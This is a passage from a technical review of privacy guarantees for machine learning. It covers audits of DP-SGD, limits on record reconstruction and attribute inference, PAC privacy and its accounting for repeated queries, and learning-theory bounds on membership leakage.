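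Wang and colleagues also find that the guarantee weakens as the number of parameters grows. In one case, the standard proof implies that an adversary who misses half of the members should wrongly flag more than 40% of non-members, but with division the figure can fall below 20%. They audited single training steps in four published methods and measured more leakage in each than the standard proof allows. The audits used small datasets because a tight audit of a large one would have taken too much computation, so they don't show how much any deployed model leaks.

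Three of the four methods rely on Opacus, Meta's library for private training. According to Wang and colleagues, version 0.13 divided by the actual batch size, versions 0.14 to 1.4 by the expected size, and versions 1.5 onwards by the expected size rounded down. With rounding, adding one record usually leaves the divisor unchanged. But at a sampling rate of q = 0.01, the divisor changes from 499 to 500 when the dataset grows from 49,999 to 50,000 records, and differential privacy must hold for that pair of datasets too. A developer can avoid the problem by fixing in advance a divisor that doesn't depend on the exact number of records.

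### A filter that hides canaries from audits

Modi and colleagues asked what happens if a developer tries to lower the audited ε without changing the proved one. After each pass through the training data, their version of DP-SGD scores every image, usually by the largest number in its gradient, and permanently drops the five highest-scoring images in each class. By the end of training, it has dropped 8.3% of MNIST or 10% of CIFAR-10.

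Filtering could easily invalidate the privacy proof, because a record might influence which other records the program drops. Modi and colleagues avoid this by computing each score only from the image itself and the current model, which already has noise in it. Suppose two datasets are identical except that one contains a canary, which ranks among the top five. The program drops the canary and four ordinary images from that dataset, and the same four plus a fifth from the other. What remains of the two datasets still differs by only one image, so the usual accounting applies to the next step and the proved ε stays the same.

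With a proved ε of 10 and 400 models per audit, they measured the following with images as canaries. They used both of the shortcuts described above, which tend to raise the figures:

| Canary | MNIST, unfiltered | MNIST, filtered | CIFAR-10, unfiltered | CIFAR-10, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image altered to make the model misclassify it | 3.03 | 0 | 1.14 | 0.07 |
| Mislabelled image | 2.45 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0 |
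| Image unlike the usual variation in the data | 3.46 | 0 | 2.93 | 0 |

Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in each case. The filter worked less well on a collection of shopping records, where the audited ε rose in one test and accuracy fell by more than four points in another.

Modi and colleagues give two possible explanations. Filtered training may leak less than the proven limit, at least to an adversary who can only plant records and see the final model. Or the audits may miss leakage that a better canary would reveal.

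Some of their tests support the explanation that filtered training leaks less. They tried to design an image that would escape the filter, and it lasted about 17 of the 100 passes through the data instead of 6. But it was a weaker canary than the mislabelled image they had started from, and they found no leakage from it when they audited the filtered training. They also checked whether dropping some images exposed others. In MNIST, the most exposed ordinary image leaked far less with the filter than the canary had without it.

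Most of the audits plant one strange image among ordinary ones, which is the easiest case for a filter that removes strange images. Other results suggest that these audits may miss weaknesses in the filter. When Modi and colleagues planted 500 mislabelled images in CIFAR-10, about a quarter survived the filter, and the audited ε for the whole group fell only from 3.54 to 2.67.

An adversary who controlled gradients could even use the filter to increase leakage. Modi and colleagues inserted 500 gradients in one direction and 600 slightly smaller ones in the opposite direction, so the two sets cancelled out. The filter removed the larger gradients, which left the smaller ones uncancelled and raised the audited ε for the group from 4.43 to 27.26. These figures measure the leakage about hundreds of canaries together, so they don't contradict the proved ε of 10 for one record. Modi and colleagues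 could not reproduce the attack with images because they could not control the size of an image's gradient throughout training.

The near-zero audit results therefore don't justify claiming a smaller ε. Differential privacy must hold for every dataset, including one with enough decoys that the filter fails to remove the target, and the single-canary audits did not test such datasets.

The filter can also make a model less accurate on rare kinds of data, which average accuracy may not show. Modi and colleagues tested it on digits in two colours, with one colour rare in each class. When the rare colour made up 0.5% of a class, the filter removed every image of that colour, and the model became less accurate on the minority images.

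## Does it help to guard only against the recovery of records?

Nearly everyone in a country appears in its census, so an adversary gains little by proving that a certain person's record is there. The sensitive part is the record's contents. Similarly, a social network may have a public membership list while its members share private photographs. In such cases a developer can settle for a bound on reconstruction alone. This bound still covers every attack that attempts reconstruction, whatever its method. It can also hold with much less noise, because an adversary needs only one bit of information to determine membership but may need thousands to recover a record's contents.

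### From prior success to a limit

Suppose the adversary knows every training record except one, and knows how probable each possible content of that record is. Let κ be the adversary's prior success, where a guess counts as right if it is close enough by whatever measure the developer has chosen. Now imagine that the developer trains the network without the record. The network then contains no information about it, so the adversary is right with probability at most κ. Under pure differential privacy (δ = 0), adding the record multiplies the probability of any set of networks by at most e^ε, including the set that leads the adversary to the right guess. Therefore

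success rate ≤ e^ε κ.

With κ at one in a million and ε = 8, the limit on record recovery is about 0.3%, while the limit on membership inference is 99.97%. For DP-SGD, the limit on recovery is e^ε κ + δ, and δ can dominate when the secret is very hard to guess. For nine random digits at ε = 2, a δ of 10⁻⁵ is more than a thousand times larger than e^ε κ.

The simple formula exceeds 100% when κ is larger than e^(−ε). Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Worst Case*, give one that never does:

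success rate ≤ e^ε/(e^ε − 1 + 1/κ).

This has the same form as Thudi and colleagues' limit on the precision of membership inference. Swanberg and colleagues call two datasets neighbours if one record has been swapped for another. Under that definition, a training procedure's ε can be up to twice as large as under the definition used so far.

| Prior success κ | Limit at ε = 2 | Limit at ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
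| 1 in 2 | 88% | 99.97% |
| 1 in 10 | 45% | 99.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.7% | 75% |
| 1 in 10,000 (a random PIN) | 0.07% | 23% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0007% | 0.3% |

The top row matches the limits on membership inference, where the adversary has only two possibilities. In lower rows, a developer can use a larger ε, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of 1/κ. For nine random digits, even ε = 17 limits the adversary's chance of success to about 2.4%.

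A low limit on the probability of recovering each record can still allow an adversary to recover many. Swanberg and colleagues prove that, if the records are independent, the number recovered is limited in the same way as the number of heads from flipping one biased coin per record. With a million records and a limit of 0.3% for each, the theorem allows about 3,000 recoveries.

### Limits computed from the noise

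Converting ε into a success rate wastes information, as it did for membership. Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, describe an earlier result by Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022) that loses less. It uses *Rényi differential privacy*, which limits an average instead of the worst case. For neighbouring datasets D and D′ and a chosen α above 1, it requires

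average of (P[M(D) = w]/P[M(D′) = w])^α ≤ e^((α − 1)ε),

where the average is over networks w trained on D′. A larger α gives more weight to the most revealing networks. The resulting limit on reconstruction is (κe^ε)^((α − 1)/α).

Hayes and colleagues work directly with the distribution of the noise instead of using ε. An adversary who has a network trained without the record recovers the record with probability at most κ. They therefore ask how probable an event of probability κ can become when the record is added to the training data.

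For DP-SGD with the whole dataset in every batch, the answer comes from the two bell curves of the previous section, whose centres are two standard deviations apart when ε = 10 and δ = 10⁻⁵. If κ is 1 in 10, we place a threshold that the lower curve exceeds 10% of the time, which is 1.28 standard deviations above its centre. The higher curve exceeds this threshold 76% of the time, so no adversary can succeed more often than that. The three methods give the following limits for the same training run:

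| Method | κ = 1 in 10 | κ = 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| e^ε κ + δ | Vacuous | 2.2% |
| Rényi differential privacy | 98.9% | 0.5% |
| Distribution of the noise | 76% | 0.3% |

Hayes and colleagues also built an attack to test how tight their limit is. The adversary has a shortlist of ten images, one of which was in the training data, and sees the noisy gradient at every step. It subtracts the gradients of all the records it knows and measures how well the gradient of each shortlisted image lines up with what remains. It adds up the results over all steps and picks the image with the highest total. On CIFAR-10, with a network already trained on public photographs, the attack came very close to the limit at ε = 1, 10 and 100. The network's accuracy was 62% at ε = 1 and 89% at ε = 10, so a developer who can accept the weaker guarantee gets a much more accurate network. The gap between attack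 and limit widened for longer shortlists and larger ε, but stayed fairly small with about 1,000 candidates and ε below 10.

The same ε can allow different success rates. Hayes and colleagues fixed δ at 10⁻⁵ and the number of steps at 100, then varied the probability q that a record enters a batch, adjusting the noise to keep ε at 4. Raising q from 0.01 to 0.99 raised the limit on the attack's success rate from about 20% to about 35%, and the rate it achieved from 15% to 32%. Guessing from the shortlist succeeds 10% of the time. A developer who worries about reconstruction should calculate this limit directly, because choosing a training procedure by its ε may mean choosing the more exposed one.

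Without a shortlist, attacks are far weaker. Hayes and colleagues adjusted an image until its gradient matched the noisy gradients. This attack began to work only when ε was between 100 and 1,000 on MNIST, and between 1,000 and 10,000 on CIFAR-10. The attack that Balle, Cherubin and Hayes designed for an adversary with only the final model failed at every reasonable privacy setting. An adversary without a shortlist also has a much smaller κ, so these failures don't show that the limits are loose.

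### Guessing one attribute

Often the adversary already has most of a record and wants the rest. *Analyzing Privacy Leakage in Machine Learning via Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (Guo, Sablayrolles and Sanjabi, 2023) considers an adversary who knows every other record and part of the target record, and must guess the missing part exactly from M possible values. The paper bounds the adversary's chance of success with Fano's inequality, using the fact that Rényi differential privacy with α = 1 keeps the mutual information below ε nats.

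Their limit also lets ε grow with the logarithm of M. For example, they say the adversary's advantage is the same for membership at ε = 1 as for a ten-digit number at ε ≈ 23. This example is not very reassuring, because both limits are then about 100%. At ε = 11.5, their method limits the chance of guessing the ten-digit number to 53%, which restricts the adversary but is still high.

Their experiment with patients who take warfarin, a blood thinner, gave a stronger result. The model predicts each patient's dose, and the adversary wants to know which of three variants of a gene the patient has. Always guessing the most common variant succeeds 36.7% of the time. With enough noise for ε ≈ 2, the formula of Swanberg and colleagues would limit the adversary's success rate to 81%, while Guo and colleagues got a limit of about 43%. They trained the model three times for each patient, once with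 each variant, and measured how far the parameters moved. They could do this because the model was a linear regression, which has a single best solution.

Cherubin, Köpf and colleagues (2024), in *Closed-Form Bounds for DP-SGD against Record-level Inference Attacks*, extend the idea to neural networks. When the adversary has to decide which of two equally likely records was in the training data, their limit is approximately

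success rate ≤ Φ(q√T/σ),

where T is the number of steps, σ sets the noise, and Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. This assumes that the two records' gradients point in opposite directions at full length. If the records differ in only one attribute, their gradients may be much closer. The training program can measure the distance by trying every value of the attribute for every record in the batch. With dₜ for the largest distance at step t and C for the clipping length, the limit becomes

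success rate ≤ Φ(q√(d₁² + … + d_T²)/(2σC)).

On Purchase, a collection of shopping records, this gave 51% for whether a customer had bought a certain item and 57% for which record was present. On Adult, a collection of census records, it gave 53% for a person's age and 56% for which record was present.

These figures are approximations. The proof replaces a mixture of bell curves with a single one, which can introduce an error of up to √(qT(1 − q))/(2σ) in a quantity that can't exceed 1. For Purchase after 30 passes through the data, this bound on the error is about 1.5, so the theorem alone guarantees nothing. When Cherubin and colleagues compared their limit for whole records with an accurate numerical accountant, the two differed by at most 0.01 for σ of 1 or more and up to 50 passes. They advise against using the formula for σ below 1.

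The limit for attributes also can't be known before training. Cherubin and colleagues point out that changing an attribute could in principle reverse a record's gradient completely, which would leave the attribute as exposed as the whole record. A tighter limit has to be computed from the gradients that occur in training, so it depends on the private data, and publishing it could reveal whether someone's record was included.

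### Errors that protect and errors that don't

For a photograph or an age, a near miss may be as harmful as an exact match. Guo, Karrer and colleagues (2022), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in Private (Deep) Learning*, therefore prove a lower limit on the adversary's average squared error. For a number that can lie anywhere in a range of width w, Rényi differential privacy with α = 2 gives

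average squared error ≥ w²/(4(e^ε − 1)).

The adversary has the trained model and knows every record except the one it is trying to recover. For an age between 0 and 100 and ε = 2, its typical error is at least about 20 years.

This formula covers only *unbiased* adversaries, whose estimates average out to the true value, whatever it is. If a clinic treats only people aged 60 to 70, anyone can guess 65 and never be more than five years off. That guess is biased, so the formula doesn't cover it. Guo and colleagues have a more general formula that covers biased adversaries, but they evaluated their limits only for unbiased ones and acknowledge that real attacks on images are probably biased.

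Guo and colleagues obtain higher limits from *Fisher information leakage*, which measures how sharply the probability of the released model changes when the record changes slightly. If η² is the largest such sensitivity in any direction, an unbiased adversary's average squared error is at least 1/η². In each step of DP-SGD, the sensitivity depends on how fast the record's clipped gradient changes with the record, divided by the size of the noise. They add up the contributions of all steps. Calculating these contributions requires second derivatives, which take a lot of computation, and they also had to replace parts of the network and the clipping rule with smooth versions.

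The result is a separate number for each record. In a model that tells handwritten zeros from ones with 99.95% accuracy, the Rényi limit on the error per pixel was below 0.1, while the Fisher limit was above 1 for every image. Guo and colleagues treat a value of 1 as perfect privacy because pixel values run from 0 to 1. But a uniformly grey picture has an error of at most 0.25 on this scale. A limit above 1 therefore shows only that unbiased attacks do worse than a grey picture, and does not bound the error of the attacks an adversary would sensibly choose.

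Fisher information is more convincing as a way to rank records by how hard they are to recover. Guo and colleagues trained a model with almost no noise (ε = 1,579) and tried to recover every image. They recovered the images with the lowest predicted minimum error almost perfectly and failed on those with the highest. Some reconstructions had a smaller error than the predicted minimum, probably because the attack was biased.

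In *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, Bourne and Allison (2026) remove the restriction to unbiased adversaries. Their adversary knows all the other records and the distribution the data came from, and watches every step of training. They report the adversary's error as a fraction of the error from the best guess without the model, so a value of 1 means that training revealed nothing useful. In the simplest case, where a record consists of m independent numbers from the same bell curve and training reveals γ bits about it on average, the fraction is at least 2^(−γ/m).

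Suppose γ is 10 bits. For a record of m = 1,000 numbers, the error stays above 99.3% of its original size. For a record of a single number, it can fall to about a thousandth of its original size. Ten bits that barely help to reconstruct a whole picture can therefore reveal one sensitive detail precisely if they all concern that detail.

A large average error over the pixels doesn't rule out that second case. Suppose a tumour occupies 1% of the pixels in a chest X-ray, and an adversary recovers those pixels perfectly and nothing else. If all pixels vary equally, the overall error is still 99.5% of what it was before, although the adversary has learned the diagnosis.

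Bourne and Allison let the developer choose what to measure, such as one region of the image, its coarse outlines, or the internal features of a neural network that approximate how different two pictures look to people. The choice affects the initial uncertainty, which they estimate from sample data with 95% confidence, but not γ, which they calculate from the noise and the sampling rate before training. They obtained informative limits on four image collections even for ε above 10. But a limit for one choice of features doesn't carry over to another, so the developer has to know in advance which detail is sensitive.

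### Secrets that are easy to guess

All the limits on exact recovery depend on κ, and few real secrets are as unpredictable as random digits. Swanberg and colleagues compare nine random digits with nine-digit passwords that people choose themselves. They assume that a password's popularity falls with its rank k as 1/k^1.1, so about 11% of people would use the most popular one. At ε = 8, the limit is 0.0003% for random digits and 99.7% for the most popular password.

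The bound is stronger for people with unusual passwords, because Swanberg and colleagues calculate κ for the guess the adversary actually makes. Earlier bounds used the most probable guess for everyone. If the adversary guesses the millionth most popular password, the guess has at most about a 0.008% chance of being right.

Partial knowledge also raises κ. An adversary who has seen someone type the first two digits of a random PIN has only 100 possibilities left. At ε = 4, the limit rises from 0.5% to 36%, with no change to the model or its training. A developer can't observe what adversaries already know, so any particular value of κ is an assumption.

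For names, even an estimate is difficult. Swanberg and colleagues took 500 passages from the emails of Enron, a bankrupt energy company, hid a name in each, and used the language model GPT-2 to judge how probable each candidate was. They call the resulting limits approximate. The limits would not hold against someone who knew the company's staff, because that person would guess better than GPT-2.

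### From a membership test to a reconstruction

A developer who gives up on hiding membership may also fail to prevent reconstruction, because an adversary with a good membership test can try it on every possible content of a record and keep the one that passes. The attack by Hayes and colleagues does essentially this with the candidates on its shortlist.

The method works under three conditions. The adversary needs a list that contains the true record and is short enough to search. The test must distinguish the true record from similar candidates, such as the same patient with a different diagnosis, which is harder than distinguishing it from an unrelated record. The test must also produce few false alarms over the whole list. Suppose the test accepts the true record half the time and wrongly accepts one in a thousand of the other candidates, and the adversary picks at random from the accepted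 candidates. With 100 candidates there is usually no false alarm, and the adversary succeeds about 48% of the time. With a million candidates there are about 1,000 false alarms, and the adversary succeeds only about 0.05% of the time.

Differential privacy sets a minimum rate of false alarms. If swapping one record for another changes no probability by more than a factor of e⁸, a test that recognises the true record half the time must accept a wrong candidate at least once in about 6,000 tries. With a million candidates, that means at least 168 false alarms on average, so picking one of the accepted candidates at random finds the true record about 0.3% of the time, which matches e^ε κ.

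Without such a guarantee, even a very long list of candidates may not stop the adversary. If the test also responds to partly correct candidates, the adversary can find a nine-digit number one digit at a time, with at most 90 tests instead of a billion.

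## Can a bound be fitted to the data instead of the worst case?

A developer who uses differential privacy has to add enough noise for every possible dataset, including datasets that nobody will ever collect. If an algorithm gives nearly the same output on all the datasets that are likely to arise, much of this noise may be unnecessary. Xiao and Devadas therefore proposed *PAC privacy*, in which the developer measures how much the output varies and sets the noise accordingly. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a term from learning theory.)

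The definition starts from a stated probability distribution for the secret dataset and a criterion for a successful attack, such as naming a patient's diagnosis. An algorithm is PAC private if no adversary who sees its output can succeed with more than a chosen probability, even with unlimited computing power and knowledge of the algorithm and the distribution. Developers enforce PAC privacy by limiting the mutual information between the dataset and the output, which limits every attack's success rate through the inequality given earlier.

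The procedure has four steps:

1. The developer states the distribution. The usual choice is a random half of a pool of records.
2. A program draws many datasets from this distribution and runs the algorithm on each.
3. It measures how much the outputs vary.
4. It secretly draws one dataset, adds Gaussian noise to the output for that dataset, and releases the result.

Nobody has to prove anything about how the algorithm works. Xiao and Devadas see this as a major advantage, because worst-case proofs for complicated algorithms often give loose bounds or are impossible.

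### How much noise is enough

Suppose the output is a single number with variance s², and the program adds independent Gaussian noise with variance v. The noisy output then has variance s² + v. Among all distributions with a given variance, the bell curve has the highest entropy, so the entropy of the noisy output is at most ½ ln(2πe(s² + v)). Once the dataset is fixed, only the noise is random, and its entropy is ½ ln(2πev). The mutual information is the difference between the two entropies:

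I ≤ ½ ln(1 + s²/v) ≤ s²/(2v).

The last step holds because ln(1 + x) is never larger than x. To stay within a budget of B nats, the program can therefore use

v = s²/(2B).

*SIMD-PAC-DB* (Battiston, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to the answers of a database.

Suppose a hospital calculates a recommended dose from a random half of its patient records, and the result has a standard deviation of 0.2 mg across different halves. With a budget of 0.02 nats, the noise needs a standard deviation of 1 mg. No adversary can then guess correctly more than about 60% of the time whether a particular patient was in the chosen half.

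If the output consists of many numbers, the program measures the directions in which they vary together and adds noise only in those directions. The total noise therefore doesn't have to grow with the length of the output, whereas it generally does under differential privacy.

The rule is often too cautious. *Breaking the Gaussian Barrier* (Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2025) shows that the variance-based limit is tight only if the output follows a bell curve. If the output is one of two equally likely numbers, it can't reveal more than ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, so a budget of 0.7 nats requires no noise. The rule would still add noise whose variance is about 71% of the output's.

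### Why repeated queries broke the accounting

An online service answers many queries about the same secret dataset, and users choose each query after seeing the earlier answers. Drawing a new dataset for every query wouldn't solve the problem, because after enough draws almost every record would have been in at least one dataset, and an adversary could answer "member" every time and almost always be right.

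The obvious accounting method sets the noise for each query using the original distribution and adds up the budgets. Zhu and colleagues explain that this method protects only against an adversary who has not yet learned anything. Suppose there are 128 equally likely datasets, and earlier answers have convinced the adversary that the secret one is equally likely to be A or B. The adversary submits a query whose answer is 1 for dataset A and 0 for all the others. Across the 128 datasets, the variance of the answer is about 0.008, and the program sets the noise to match. But given what the adversary knows, the variance is 0.25. With a small budget, the answer then reveals about 32 times the amount budgeted for it.

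An earlier theorem by Xiao covers such adversaries, but its bound grows with the square of the number of queries unless the developer adds enough noise for every possible distribution of the secret. That much noise removes the advantage of measuring how the output varies.

Zhu and colleagues' program instead tracks what the best adversary would believe. It starts with the original probabilities of the candidate datasets and updates them by Bayes' rule after each noisy answer, so a candidate becomes more probable if its true answer is close to the released one. It then sets the noise for the next query using the variance under the updated probabilities, which is 0.25 in the example.

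Each answer therefore adds at most its budget b to what the earlier answers revealed, so T answers reveal at most bT nats in total. The proof assumes that the adversary has no other source of information about which dataset the program drew.

### A million answers about photographs

Zhu and colleagues used this method for *private prediction*, in which the developer protects a model's answers and keeps the model itself on a server. Answers are easier to protect than parameters because networks trained on slightly different data usually have very different parameters but give mostly the same answers.

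One experiment used 128 subsets of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, with each image in exactly 64 subsets. A network was trained on each subset, and one of the networks was secretly chosen to answer queries. All 128 networks classified each queried image, so the program could calculate the variance of their votes exactly. It then added noise to the chosen network's vote and released only the winning label.

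With a budget of 2⁻³² nats per query, 87.79% of the answers were correct, and membership inference could succeed at most 51.08% of the time after a million queries. That limit follows from the total budget for a million queries, which is 1,000,000 × 2⁻³², or about 0.000233 nats. For a prior of ½ and a success rate of ½ + x, the inequality between information and success is approximately 2x² ≤ I when x is small, where I is the total budget in nats. So x is at most √(0.000233/2), or about 0.0108, which gives 51.08%. Without the approximation, the limit reaches 100% after about 3 billion queries.

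Such a small budget requires so much noise that the answers become useless when the networks disagree. If one network votes for a different label from the other 127, the noise on each label has a standard deviation of about 4,000, while a vote counts as 1, so the released label is practically a coin toss between the two. But if all 128 networks agree, the variance is zero and the program adds no noise. Once the budget is this small, reducing it further makes little difference to accuracy, which was 87.90% at 2⁻¹⁶ nats per query.

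The method depends on exact agreement. When Zhu and colleagues added the noise to the networks' confidence figures instead of their votes, accuracy at 2⁻³² nats fell to 33.41%. It also works less well on tasks where networks trained on different halves disagree more often:

| Task | Trained on all the data | Trained on half, no noise | 2⁻³² nats per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income from census records | 87.39% | 87.17% | 85.84% |
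| CIFAR-10 | 97.37% | 95.80% | 87.79% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes) | 84.02% | 77.79% | 56.11% |
| Film reviews | 87.10% | 85.13% | 69.10% |

They also attacked the system, using the best possible rule for guessing membership from the answers. At 2⁻²⁴ nats per query, the attack was right 50.47% of the time after a million queries, while the limit was 67.09%. Part of this gap may come from the queries, which were random training images, and a cleverer adversary might find more revealing ones. The accounting is also loose, because it counts unanimous answers as using the full per-query budget even though they reveal nothing about the secret.

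### A model that anyone can query

To avoid running out of budget, a developer can use the private answers to train a second model and publish it. Like the student model in PATE, the published model can't reveal more about the secret subset than the answers did.

Zhu and colleagues had their system label 210,000 ImageNet photographs of the same ten kinds of object as CIFAR-10. Only 58.66% of the labels were correct, because these photographs look different from the training images. They then kept a label only if the noise was very unlikely to have changed it, which in practice mostly selects photographs on which the networks agree. About 84,000 photographs remained, with over 95% labeled correctly. A network trained on them reached 91.86% accuracy on CIFAR-10, with membership inference limited to 50.49%.

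The new network was more accurate than the private answers it had learned from, partly because the public photographs were more varied. But the developer needs a large collection of similar public data, which can be unlabelled. Zhu and colleagues knew of no suitable collection for their other five tasks, so they tested the method only on CIFAR-10.

### Language models

*PACZero* (Ertan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies PAC privacy to fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing language model further on private data. At each step, the program picks a random direction and measures every record's loss after shifting the parameters slightly forward and slightly back along it. For each of 128 subsets, the shift that lowers the average loss counts as that subset's vote. If the vote is unanimous, the program makes the shift without using any of the privacy budget. Otherwise, it randomises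 the secret subset's vote. In one version, it follows the majority instead, which is the same whichever subset is secret, so the mutual information is exactly zero.

With this version, a model with 6.7 billion parameters classified the sentiment of short texts with 91.63% accuracy. The same kind of training without privacy reached 93.58%, and the better of two differentially private methods reached 93.8% at ε = 2. On questions about a passage, this version scored 77.1 and the same differentially private method scored 82.9.

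The main drawback is the amount of computation. Every step evaluates every record in the pool twice, so 1,000 steps on a pool of 1,000 records took two million evaluations. Ertan and colleagues say that larger collections would need a version that uses only some of the records at each step, and a new privacy proof.

*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani, 2026) extends private prediction to text generation. Its system uses 128 small add-ons for the language model GPT-2, trained on overlapping halves of about 2,000 Wikipedia articles, and the resulting models vote on every token. All 128 agreed on 83.4% of tokens. With a privacy budget of 2⁻³² nats per token, the system predicted the next token correctly 42.4% of the time, compared with 38.2% for the public model and 43.9% for a model trained on all the articles. It kept about 74% of the improvement from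 the private data.

Running 128 models made the system five times slower, even though the models shared most of their parameters. Each token also counts as a query, so the budget for a million queries covers only 2,000 answers of 500 tokens.

Because there were only 128 possible secrets, Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani could estimate the actual leakage from how uncertain the best adversary remained. The estimate was about 17% of the leakage counted under the bound. The models also disagreed on about 17% of tokens, which probably explains why the actual leakage was lower.

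### What the stated distribution leaves out

Most training sets are a single sample from an unknown distribution. A program can create the necessary uncertainty artificially by drawing a random half of a pool of data, but the guarantee then covers only which half it drew. The proof assumes that the adversary may already know the whole pool, so anything the output reveals about the pool doesn't count as leakage.

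In an extreme case, a system could publish the entire pool. Its output would have zero mutual information with the secret, because it would be the same whichever half the program had drawn. This would be harmless against an adversary who already has the pool and disastrous against anyone else. The majority vote in PACZero also uses the whole pool, though much less openly, so every record can influence the model, whether or not it belongs to the secret subset. Ertan and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't limit what an adversary without the pool could learn about it, and they leave open how much that is. A patient may care mainly about whether the hospital's pool contains her record at all, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

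Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani found a similar problem with memorised text. They made each model reproduce a canary if and only if its subset contained it, and found a budget at which an adversary could not detect whether the secret subset contained the canary. But the system produced the canary at about the same rate in both cases, so someone reading the output could still learn it. This happened because half the models voted for the canary, and with so much noise any token with votes has a good chance of winning.

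Duplicates can remove even this randomness. If a telephone number appears in 20 records of the pool, the chance that a given subset contains none of them is less than one in a million. All 128 models may then have memorised the number, and the program would release it without noise.

### Rare records and rare outputs

Mutual information is an average, so the protection for a rare record depends on how often the stated distribution includes it. Suppose a patient's record raises the output by 1 and nothing else affects it. If the program includes her record half the time, the variance is 0.25, and a budget of 0.02 nats requires noise with a standard deviation of 2.5. With that noise, the best adversary guesses correctly 58% of the time whether her record was included.

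But suppose the stated distribution includes her in only one dataset in 1,000. The variance falls to about 0.001 and the standard deviation of the noise to 0.16. Whenever she is in the data, the output rises by more than six standard deviations, and anyone who knows what to look for will notice. The average leakage stays within the budget because she is so rarely included. Differential privacy would give her the same limit however improbable her record was. A developer who uses PAC privacy to protect unusual people should therefore include each record half the time. Zhu and colleagues did this, so their limit of 51.08% applies to each CIFAR-10 image separately.

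Even then, the limit on mutual information is an average over the secret and the noise, so it doesn't by itself rule out the rare but complete leaks described earlier. Gaussian noise doesn't cause such leaks.

The guarantee can also fail if the program underestimates the variance. Suppose an algorithm outputs 0 for all but one dataset in 10,000, for which it outputs 1,000. After 1,000 trial runs, there is a 90% chance that every output has been 0. The program would then add no noise, although the true variance is about 100. Xiao and Devadas calculate how many runs are enough for a chosen level of confidence, but in some later work the program stops running trials when the measured variance settles.

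Zhu and colleagues avoid estimation by running all 128 candidates, but a list this short is vulnerable to outside information. Suppose an adversary knows the list and learns elsewhere whether each of ten particular images was in the chosen subset. Each of the other 127 subsets has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching on all ten, so usually only the chosen subset is left, and the adversary then knows which of the 50,000 images were in it. The proof assumes the adversary has no such information, whereas differential privacy holds even against an adversary who knows every record but one.

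### What a "matching" ε compares

Zhu and colleagues describe their limit of 51.08% as the same membership guarantee as differential privacy with ε = 0.04 and δ = 10⁻⁵, where they found ε by setting the formula for membership inference equal to 51.08%. The comparison is correct for that success rate, but differential privacy with ε = 0.04 would guarantee much more. For any dataset, adding or removing a record could change the probability of any output by only about 4%, apart from δ. If the developer applied differential privacy to the whole pool, it would also hide whether a record was in the pool.

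Accuracy comparisons need similar care. Zhu and colleagues compare their 87.79% accuracy with 72.32%, the best result they know of for DP-SGD on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1 without public photographs. A developer who uses DP-SGD can publish the network and allow unlimited queries, while the 87.79% is for a service that keeps its networks secret and has a finite budget.

PAC privacy has one advantage over differential privacy when an attacker guesses the membership of several records at once. Guessing them all correctly is harder to begin with, so the same budget caps the attacker's success at a lower rate, whereas under differential privacy ε grows with the size of the group. But Xiao and Devadas show that differential privacy implies PAC privacy under assumptions about the prior, and that the reverse is not true in general.

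PACZero shows how much the two guarantees can differ. Its zero-information version limits membership inference to 50% success, which "matches" ε = 0 and δ = 0. A training procedure that actually had ε = 0 and δ = 0 couldn't learn anything from its data, but PACZero's model can, because its guarantee doesn't limit what the model learns from the pool.

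## Why are learning-theory bounds loose for deep networks?

PAC privacy takes part of its name from learning theory, where researchers have tried for decades to prove that a model will do as well on new data as on its training data. The *generalisation gap* is the difference between a model's error on new data and its error on its training data. A network that misclassifies 2% of its training images and 12% of new ones has a gap of 10 percentage points. Membership inference exploits this kind of difference between members and non-members, so a bound on the gap might seem to limit leakage.

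### The gap and membership inference

Suppose an adversary answers "member" whenever the network classifies a record correctly. With the network above, this rule is right for 98% of members and 12% of non-members, so it succeeds 55% of the time if the two are equally likely. For any classifier, the rule's success rate is 50% plus half the gap between training and test accuracy, so a large gap proves that the model leaks. Yeom and colleagues published this argument in 2018. Del Grosso, Pichler and colleagues (2021), in *Bounding Information Leakage in Machine Learning*, extended it to other priors and to measures of error that have no maximum but are rarely large.

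In the other direction, low leakage implies a small gap. Let I be the mutual information, in nats, between the trained parameters and a training set of n independently drawn records. If the error on each record lies between 0 and 1, then

average gap ≤ 2 × (best success rate − ½) ≤ √(I/(2n)).

The best success rate is the highest that any adversary can reach in membership inference, on average over the records. The left-hand inequality restates the rule above. The right-hand one takes two steps. Because the records are independent, the parameters contain at most I/n nats of information about the average record. Pinsker's inequality then implies that no test can accept real pairs (a model and one of its training records) and sham pairs (a model and a fresh record) at rates that differ by more than √(I/(2n)) on average. Xu and Raginsky proved the outer inequality, between the gap and the mutual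 information, in 2017.

With 50,000 records and I = 1,000 nats, the average gap is at most 10 percentage points and membership inference succeeds at most 55% of the time. For some tasks, a developer can't reduce I to zero without losing accuracy, because an accurate model has to contain information about its training records.

Both limits apply to averages over training runs. Del Grosso and colleagues also prove a limit on the probability of a large gap in a single run. For errors between 0 and 1, it implies that the probability of a gap of g or more is at most (I + 1)/(2ng²). In the example, this still allows a 25% chance that a run has a gap of 20 points or more.

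Nobody can calculate I for an ordinary deep network, and the same is true of maximal leakage. Del Grosso and colleagues could estimate the best adversary's success for a linear regression with 20 features, where the possible results of training follow bell curves. They could not do the same calculation for neural networks, which have too many parameters.

### A tiny gap with complete leakage

A small gap between the error on training data and the error on new inputs does not limit leakage. Del Grosso and colleagues describe a model that predicts a number and keeps a copy of its training records. For an input from the training set, the model outputs the stored answer, so its error is zero. For any other input, its error varies around a small chosen value D. If D is 0.01 and the error on new inputs always lies between 0.005 and 0.015, the gap is only 0.01, but an adversary who checks whether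 the error is zero identifies every member of the training set. Reducing D can make the gap arbitrarily small without making the attack less successful. Neural networks can approximate any reasonable function, so Del Grosso and colleagues say a real network could behave this way.

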